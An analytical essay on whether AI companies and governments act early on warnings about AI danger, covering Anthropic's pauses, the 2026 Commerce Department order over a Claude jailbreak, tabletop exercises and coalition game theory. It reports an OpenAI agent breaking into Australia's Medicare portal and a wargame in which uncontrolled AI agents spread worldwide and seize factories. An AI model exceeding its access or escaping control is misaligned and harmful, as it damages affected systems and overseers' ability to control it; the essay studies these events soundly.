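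A six-week pause in pretraining is a real sacrifice in a close race. If Anthropic's nearest competitor were three months behind, the delay would use up almost half of the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

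The company was more cautious about its other new step. Amodei proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes that people can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has the form of Karnofsky's if-then commitments, but it doesn't specify what evidence would trigger a stop or how to test for it, so nobody outside the company could tell when it should stop.

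### Withholding a model or making it weaker

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Those organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, whereas a government order took two of its models off the market in June.

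Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else by restricting the model, at least for a time. The overall cost is hard to estimate, because a company that refuses to sell a model widely also advertises how powerful the model is. Anthropic could hope that some of the people it turned away would buy a later version.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain.

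That is a modest sacrifice, and Kimi remained far better at hacking than the model it replaced. It was still worth making because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, which it did on 4 November. Users can remove filters from a model they run themselves, but adding knowledge it never learned is harder. The change does not seem to have hurt the model's standing. By early December, Kimi led downloadable models on one independent index, according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

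Moonshot's decision shows that a company can take a costly precaution without a treaty, and that Chinese companies may do so, not only American ones. However, neither this decision nor the Mythos restriction shows whether a company would give up most of a model's value.

### Reporting one's own failure

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

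How to interpret the delay depends on when OpenAI understood what its agent had done. If its staff discovered the break-in only in September, better monitoring would be the remedy. If they knew in June, somebody had a clear warning and did not pass it on to the people whose system was affected. It is also possible that engineers saw an odd log entry in June but nobody with authority to call Canberra recognised what it was.

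Any company that did know would have had reasons to wait. A prompt report is sure to embarrass the company, and it brings questions from regulators and perhaps lawsuits, while an incident with minor effects might never come to light. Suppose reporting at once would do a company 10 units of damage, and staying silent would do 40 if someone found out. Silence would then do less damage on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in four. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have made bad news more damaging.

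During those three months, the portal's operators could not check what else the agent had touched or close the gap it had used, and other governments could not look for similar break-ins. Earlier disclosure of OpenAI's other incidents would also have been useful. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

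The Australian government reacted with plans for tougher rules, which may persuade one company that it should have reported at once and another that it should have said nothing. To get early reports, a regulator would need to punish late reports much more than prompt ones. In the example above, raising the penalty for silence from 40 to 100 would make reporting the better choice whenever the chance of discovery was above one in ten.

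Companies sometimes disclose dangerous findings. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, after telling the American government. But those flaws were in other people's work, and finding them made both companies look capable as well as responsible.

### Which costs the evidence shows

Lost business is the drawback people most expect, but the evidence for it is weak. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, after a record sale that raised $81 billion, when Amodei announced the six-week delay. The shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is a poor guide to lost sales, which would appear later if at all, and investors may have been reacting to other news.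 Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that investors automatically punish caution.

Employees seem more likely to punish a company for carrying on than for slowing down. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Over the summer, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow development. Amodei argues that many recruits choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors copy those practices to win them back. A company that slowed down might still lose ambitious engineers to a faster one, but none of these cases is an example of that.

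Companies that warn about AI are also sometimes accused of raising false alarms. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, called Anthropic's June proposal for pausing AI a "quasi-doomer revival". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) complains that warning about AI gets his company accused of hype, "doomerism" and trying to write rules that suit itself. These accusations have not stopped Anthropic from giving warnings, but they may have weakened its case with politicians, particularly when its own tests were ambiguous.

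The fear of losing influence is the most clearly documented motive, because Anthropic gave it as a reason for rewriting its policy. Anthropic argued that a careful company that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research or shape what others do. This could be true, but it is difficult to check, and it suits a company that would like to stay in front anyway. Anthropic's own history is also evidence against the argument, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both followed with similar frameworks by mid-2024, while Anthropic's stricter promise was still in force. Amodei concedes that a company can lead by example without having the best model.

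Fear of falling behind is different from fear of being blamed. AI companies' behaviour therefore fits the view that people speed up to get the technology before others do at least as well as it fits the view that social and political consequences deter them from acting on a warning. Mowshowitz fairly summarises the mixed record when he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

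### Keeping a promise or rewriting it

The decision rule for acting first can help predict when an if-then commitment will hold. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Larkfield's expected benefit from withholding a model is 21. Larkfield would lose 10 in trust by openly breaking its promise, but only 2 by rewriting the promise beforehand with a reasonable explanation. The table shows how Larkfield would fare with an easy safeguard and a difficult one.

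| Larkfield's choice | Safeguard costs 15 | Safeguard costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 21 − 15 = 6 | 21 − 25 = −4 |
| Break it openly | −10 | −10 |
| Rewrite it first | −2 | −2 |

Larkfield keeps the promise when the safeguard is easy and rewrites it when the safeguard is difficult. If it couldn't rewrite the promise, Larkfield would keep it in both cases, because losing 4 is better than losing 10.

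Anthropic met the level 3 standard in its safety policy, which it says it could do alone at reasonable cost. It then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that might have forced it to stop, and said openly that this was why it acted then. One company's history cannot prove that others will do the same, and Anthropic may be right that its old promise to stop would have done little good by itself. But a similar promise from another company is likely to be weakest when keeping it would be most expensive.

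The promise still did some good by giving Anthropic's engineers a deadline for building safeguards and other companies something to copy. Anthropic also delayed its next model in November 2026 although no rule clearly required it to, so a company with a weaker promise will not always carry on. The stricter promise would have added some assurance that Anthropic would still stop under a different chief executive, or just after a competitor had overtaken it.

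In the example, Larkfield would keep even the difficult promise if the penalty for rewriting it were more than 4. A company could make a promise harder to rewrite by giving outsiders a veto over changes, or by agreeing that a weaker version takes effect only after six months. Anthropic has done neither. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December 2026, allows the company to publish a change on the day it takes effect.

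## Whether governments act on warnings about AI

Larkfield's chief executive can rewrite the company's promises, but the government has also seen the test result, and ministers can order the company to withhold the model. Governments have little experience with such decisions, and much of the evidence about how officials would approach one comes from simulated crises.

### Four rehearsed crises

RAND has run these exercises 52 times across nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. In a typical one, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the American president's senior national security team. They hear a briefing, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

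The Two Moonshots scenario most closely resembles the ministers' problem with the foreign laboratory. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

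Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of a game, starting in spring 2025. In the game, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players learn only a week later that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. By then the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

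Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

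| Exercise | What players most wanted to know | What they favoured | Political concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Whether the Chinese and American technical claims were true, and whether coming first would bring a lasting advantage | Often investment and looser energy rules; beyond that, they split over China | Stability between the United States and China |
| Robot Insurgency | Who was responsible | Shutting down infected systems, protecting infrastructure, working with other countries | Public panic, civil rights |
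| Viral Uplift | Whether AI had transformed biological threats or only added to them | Better biological surveillance and early warning | Escalation, harm to science and commerce |
| European sessions | Whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis | Proposals included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems | Admitting a failure of oversight, choosing which countries to share intelligence with |

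### Agreeing on the danger but not the remedy

Players in Robot Insurgency could not settle on a response until they knew who was behind the attack, because the most effective responses ruled one another out. If China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and try to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks, and a government that had just mobilised against China would have trouble getting that help.

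The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues also report that players responded more aggressively because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. This is only weak evidence against the idea that doubt leads officials to wait, since the players were responding to an attack that had already killed people.

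In Two Moonshots, players heard the same briefing and gave opposite advice. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The warning seems to have strengthened the fear each player already had, and for the first group it was a reason to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma model.

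Players who thought that getting AGI first would bring an advantage also wanted a response so fast that the government would have to cut short its usual procedures. Lawyers, diplomats and other departments can object during those procedures, so a government in a hurry could escape much of the political restraint on acting first by not consulting them.

The European officials got stuck earlier in the process. Nobody had agreed beforehand when a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not independently assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's account, which might have been biased. Larkfield's government could avoid this second problem by repeating the test itself, if it employed people who knew how.

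Faced with a surprise pandemic, participants in the Viral Uplift exercises gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the exercises, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), they thought that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible and preferred to build resilience, for example with more medical countermeasures. Early warning helps governments detect a danger, but it doesn't help them decide who should act on it.

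### Allies, law and blame in the exercises

The European sessions provide the best evidence that officials consider the political damage of acting. Acting against FlowGPT's developer, a strategic asset, meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had funded, and accepting economic damage. Officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

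However, the designers of the exercise had written the government's support for the company into the story, so the players could be expected to consider it. The sessions show that senior officials recognise this kind of embarrassment when it is presented to them, but are much weaker evidence that it would stop a real cabinet from acting.

In two of the four Robot Insurgency runs, the American players discussed how to prevent public panic, and in two they raised civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into large numbers of connected products. They also wanted to know how much their emergency measures would damage the economy. They discussed other countries mainly as partners whose help they needed, and in every run those partners included China. Smith and colleagues do not report anyone worrying that the world would blame the United States for moving first.

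The danger of destabilising relations with China restrained some players in Two Moonshots. How seriously they considered taking that risk depended on how large an advantage they expected AGI to bring. Burdette and Demelash made a similar argument about preventive war. This suggests that beliefs about the technology may influence how far officials will go more than concern for reputation does.

### Why a rehearsal is a poor forecast

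In a two-hour exercise, a player can recommend shutting down a country's power stations without risking an election, a career or an ally. If those risks discourage real leaders from acting first, the exercise will make leaders look more willing to act than they are.

The format also makes it hard to do nothing. A facilitator asks the group for a recommendation, so players cannot set the report aside or wait for another department to raise it. They have little reason to doubt the warning, because it is part of the story. Disbelief and inaction, two of the main ways a warning can fail, are therefore unlikely to occur.

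The players are also not always people who would make the decision. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. In its invitations, RAND favoured officials who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, and these officials may take warnings about AI more seriously than an average minister would.

Girven says the series aims for preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises serve that aim well because they show which information and powers officials would look for and not find. Real cases are needed to show whether officials would act, and there were two in 2026.

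### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the American government acted on a warning about an AI model before anyone had publicly reported serious harm from it. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Amazon told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, which it feared would give users access to the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Officials had also tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

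| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order calls for a voluntary scheme under which developers show the government new models before release |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use the two models, and Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stays off |
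| 30 June | Commerce lifts the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | The models return |

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it could comply only by shutting out Americans as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used export law to get a recall they could not get under any other law.

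*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

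Both grounds were weak. The department had previously tried to control a model's weights, the files that contain what the model has learned, but never the model itself. Companies also relied on three opinions the department had published, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that using software remotely is not an export. And a regulation about particular countries is an odd basis for an order that applied equally to Canadians and Russians. One customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

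### What the warning amounted to

The letter gave no details, and the two sides described the danger very differently. In the government's account, which Mayer Brown relays from public reporting, the jailbreak opened up abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company saw, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak.

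In the decision rule's terms, Anthropic was mainly disputing r, the share of the harm that acting would avert. It accepted that narrow jailbreaks existed and expected someone to find a broad one eventually. But if anyone could get the same help from a competitor's model, withdrawing Fable would protect nobody. This is a good argument if Anthropic's description of the evidence was accurate. An official might reply that a narrow jailbreak is often the first step towards a broad one, and that the government should act before somebody finds the broad one. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge which position was right.

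Anthropic also objected to the standard, saying that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted Congress to write it into law, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter, because letters of this kind do not need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should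 examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

Some people also suspected the government's motives. In February the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that secrecy about the order encouraged speculation that officials were singling the company out. Officials would have sent the same letter whether they feared a cyberattack or disliked Anthropic, and the government had given the public no way to tell which was the reason.

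### The reversal

In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that talks with Anthropic had made significant progress and that suitable safeguards were in place, but he kept the right to change his mind. Four days later he withdrew the remaining restrictions, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds.

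Officials may have ended the order because it had achieved what they wanted. One had said at the start that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. On that account, the order gave the government time to do this and ended roughly on schedule. The lawsuit, the criticism and customers' complaints may also have made the restrictions too awkward to keep. Allies had lost tools they were using for their own cyber security. If such pressure ended the order, the political difficulty of acting first shortened the action but did not prevent it.

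Either way, the case counts against the view that governments are reluctant to act first. The Commerce Department acted on disputed evidence, with doubtful legal authority, against an American company with hundreds of millions of users. It could do so because acting first required little of it beyond one letter, which no other department had to approve. Anthropic lost the sales and its customers lost the service. An actor that can shift most of the losses onto others has a low K, and will act even when p is modest.

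Anthropic's conduct fits the view that recipients doubt warnings. It examined the jailbreak, judged it minor and kept the models on sale until the government forced it to stop. The company knew its model better than anyone and may well have been right, but it also had the most to lose from believing the warning.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The second case began when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Much of that encryption depends on problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve in a reasonable time. The companies disclosed the findings in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the American government and then consulted it on what to disclose and when.

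The public learned of the problem in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Its notice mentioned that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries but did not describe them. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice that night. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real but said there was no immediate threat, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of the public statements.

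Anthropic and OpenAI also acted on the warning themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they brought forward their switch to the new methods from several years away to 2027. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish how their models had made them.

Two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum methods. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, but within three days the public had heard both that the new methods might have a weakness and that everyone should hurry to adopt them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The price of Bitcoin plunged, and an American official told people they did not need to hoard food.

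Still, hardly anyone argued that the government should not have acted, partly because it had done so little. The NSA gave advice, but replacing the encryption is up to thousands of organisations, which had three days to consider it before the companies explained themselves. It is too early to say how many will follow the advice. The companies have chosen not to reveal exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long officials took to respond.

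### Why one response met resistance and the other did not

In June the burden of acting fell on one company and its customers, who had not agreed to it. In December almost everyone who uses encryption shared the burden, and the two companies that gave the warning were among the first to accept their part. People who lost money on Bitcoin had reason to be angry, but no agency had ordered them to do anything.

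The December step was also purely defensive, and worth taking even if the warning proved wrong. Organisations already needed the new encryption as protection against future quantum computers, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that operators of national security systems already faced a deadline on 1 January. A small addition to the decision rule shows how much this matters. Let B be the benefit of acting if the danger is real, and G the benefit that comes whether it is real or not. Acting is worthwhile when

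p × B + G > K

Suppose acting on a warning brings a benefit of 60 if the warning is true, and has drawbacks of 25 either way. Withdrawing a model brings no benefit if the warning is false, so people will support it only if they think the danger is more than about 42 percent likely. If switching encryption brings an additional benefit of 20 whether or not the warning is true, people will support it if they think the danger is more than about 8 percent likely. Somebody who thought the AI companies were probably exaggerating could still support switching.

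Waiting was also riskier in December. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they had the means. An organisation that switches to new encryption in 2028 cannot protect messages copied in 2026.

The government withheld its evidence in December, as it had in June, but its secrecy caused less suspicion because other people had seen some of the evidence. Two competing AI companies had made discoveries separately, and British officials confirmed them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that the matter was urgent. In June the public had only the word of a government that was in a dispute with the company it was accusing. When officials cannot publish their evidence, showing it to people with different interests seems to be a fair substitute.

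The two cases also differ in authority, though this may have mattered less than it seems. The NSA was giving guidance to the operators it normally advises, while the Commerce Department was stretching an export law. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Nobody issued an order, so there was no legal power to dispute, but OpenAI still complained that such reviews were not sustainable. Companies appear to object to losing customers whether or not the government has the law on its side.

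There are only two cases, and they differ in almost every respect, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the outcomes. Still, Larkfield's situation is much closer to the June case, because the cost of the remedy would fall on one company and its customers.

The chief executive would also notice how the government treated each company. A company that expects to be consulted has a reason to report a bad test result early, but the prospect of a sudden recall gives it a reason to delay. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera doubted that the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

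### The power to act next time

Governments will need legal power to act on the next warning, and the American government's current powers are piecemeal. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the June executive order directed a group led by the NSA to develop a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Just Security argues that the president could not have created a compulsory licence by executive order alone, because that would have required authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

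Companies may not feel free to refuse the administration's framework, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August without making it public, which makes it hard for companies to prepare and prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it equally.

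In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord gives officials little to enforce when a company disagrees with them about a danger, as Anthropic did in June.

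The government has made some progress on deciding who should respond. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton spoke for the administration about the cryptography findings in December. No office used to be responsible for turning a warning into a decision. A body like this could take on that role, though it cannot give the government legal powers that Congress has not granted.

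The pending Remote Access Security Act would supply part of it by amending the 2018 export law so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department does not have this power yet, although the June letter was based on the assumption that it did. Passing the bill would settle one of the main legal disputes over that letter. But the power would still be an export power aimed at foreign users, so a government that wanted to keep a dangerous model from everyone, including its own citizens, would again have to do so as a side effect. As Mayer Brown describes it, the bill also would not provide the open process and technical tests that Anthropic asked for.

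An American licence would do little about a foreign model that anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's framework leaves out such open models. The framework also relies on developers' cooperation, which Chinese labs have no obligation to give. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises the concern that restricting American models could even help Chinese competitors sell theirs. Like the European players in the second half of their exercise, American officials warned about a foreign open model would have no developer to put pressure on. They could strengthen the systems it might attack, tell the people most exposed what to do, and ask other governments for help.

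## Whether coalitions make acting first easier or harder

Larkfield's government has good reasons to ask others for help. If it and three allies stop selling chips to the foreign laboratory on the same day, suppliers in one country cannot take orders refused by those in another, and the laboratory's government has to spread any retaliation over four countries. Allies' support can also make an action look less aggressive, as regional backing did for Kennedy's blockade of Cuba.

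Companies may gain even more. Larkfield mainly worries that customers will leave for a competitor, and they can't if every lab with a similar model withholds it. Under the decision rule for acting first, Larkfield waited when it would have had to act alone, because its expected benefit was 21 and its cost was 25. Suppose that joint action raises the share of the harm averted from 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers the cost to 10. The expected benefit is now 0.8 × 100 × 0.7 = 56, so Larkfield acts.

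Consulting partners takes time and risks leaks, and the government may be unable to share the proof they want. Some partners will wait for someone else to lead. If a plan needs every partner to agree by a certain date, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all agree is about half with three partners and about 11 percent with ten.

### The warning about Ukraine

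American intelligence agencies concluded in October 2021 that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. President Biden shared this conclusion with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany at a summit in Rome at the end of that month, almost four months before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

The American and British governments then published an unusual amount of what they knew. On 3 December The Washington Post reported an American estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January American officials said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxies as a pretext for invasion, and the British Foreign Office named a Ukrainian politician who it said was being considered by Russia as a puppet leader. In February American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake atrocity with corpses and actors.

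Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials warned their allies but kept their sources secret, so the allies could see the Russian troops in satellite photographs but had to take the rest on trust. When a reporter asked the State Department for evidence that Russia was planning a fake film to justify an invasion, the spokesman replied, in effect, that his announcement was the evidence. Many Europeans also remembered the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, which had turned out to be wrong.

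Disbelief explains most of what France did. General Thierry Burkhard, then the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde after the invasion that the Americans had been right. French intelligence services had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly for Russia and that Russia had other options. They wrongly expected Vladimir Putin to be deterred by the cost, which they had judged correctly.

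Germany had both kinds of reason for holding back. Bruno Kahl, the head of its foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road, so he evidently did not expect it that day. Germany also got about half of its gas from Russia and had a long-standing policy against sending weapons into conflicts. In January it offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets and withheld permission for Estonia to pass on old East German howitzers.

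President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January that talk of war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. He told The Washington Post that August that announcing the danger earlier would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month, and that Russia would then have conquered the country in three days. But he was defending his own decision after the event, and in January he had also said that he saw no greater escalation than before. Ukraine began calling up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion.

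The American government believed its own warning and still put off its strongest sanctions. Secretary of State Antony Blinken argued that sanctions imposed early would lose their power to deter. Concern for an ally also played a part. In January the administration opposed a Senate bill to penalise the company behind Nord Stream 2, a new Russian gas pipeline to Germany, partly because the bill would divide Washington from Berlin. Britain flew about 2,000 anti-tank missiles to Ukraine that month without waiting for its allies.

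Allied officials spent months drafting sanctions together before Russia invaded Ukraine. Within three days of the invasion, the allies agreed to cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and to freeze much of the Russian central bank's reserves. They probably could not have acted so fast without the earlier work.

The allies had prepared to respond to a Russian invasion of Ukraine once everyone could see it, when it would be too late to prevent it. They had not agreed on what to do about anything smaller. Biden admitted this on 19 January 2022, when he said that a "minor incursion" would leave the allies fighting over how to respond.

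### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much a clear threshold matters in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave them money. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip bought earned every player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

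Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each.

| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Loss per player | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | Group avoids the loss |
| 150 | Anywhere from €10 to €20 | Group avoids the loss |
| Anywhere from 100 to 200 | €15 | Group suffers the loss |
| Anywhere from 100 to 200 | Anywhere from €10 to €20 | Group suffers the loss |

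Players coped well with not knowing how large the loss would be. When they did not know where the threshold was, they still announced ambitious targets but bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

The incentives explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone plans to buy 15 chips. A player who skips one €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15.05, so nobody gains by skipping one. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone would be better off if everyone bought more, but each player does better by leaving it to others.

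More generally, if the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip is worth buying for one's own sake when

15 ÷ w + 0.05 > 1

which means that the range has to be narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a sharp divide. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, so a modest improvement in knowledge may change nothing unless it brings the group across that divide.

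AI companies are in the same position as the groups that failed, because nobody knows what level of capability would put AI beyond human control. Anthropic and METR have struggled to tell whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. The experiments suggest that disagreement about where the danger begins matters more to cooperation than disagreement about how bad an AI catastrophe would be.

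The comparison is limited because the students were equals who played once for small sums, whereas AI companies differ in size, deal with each other for years and can watch what the others do. Repeated dealings could make cooperation easier. But the students at least knew that a threshold existed, while some people in AI dispute that there is one.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Over the summer, AI company employees asked Washington for a way to slow development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have now signed, cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay on pacing, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours.

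Endorsing a slower pace requires no sacrifice, but OpenAI also matched one of Anthropic's promises. Anthropic had offered independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. A company that moves first in public can evidently get a competitor to follow quickly, at least when the step requires little sacrifice.

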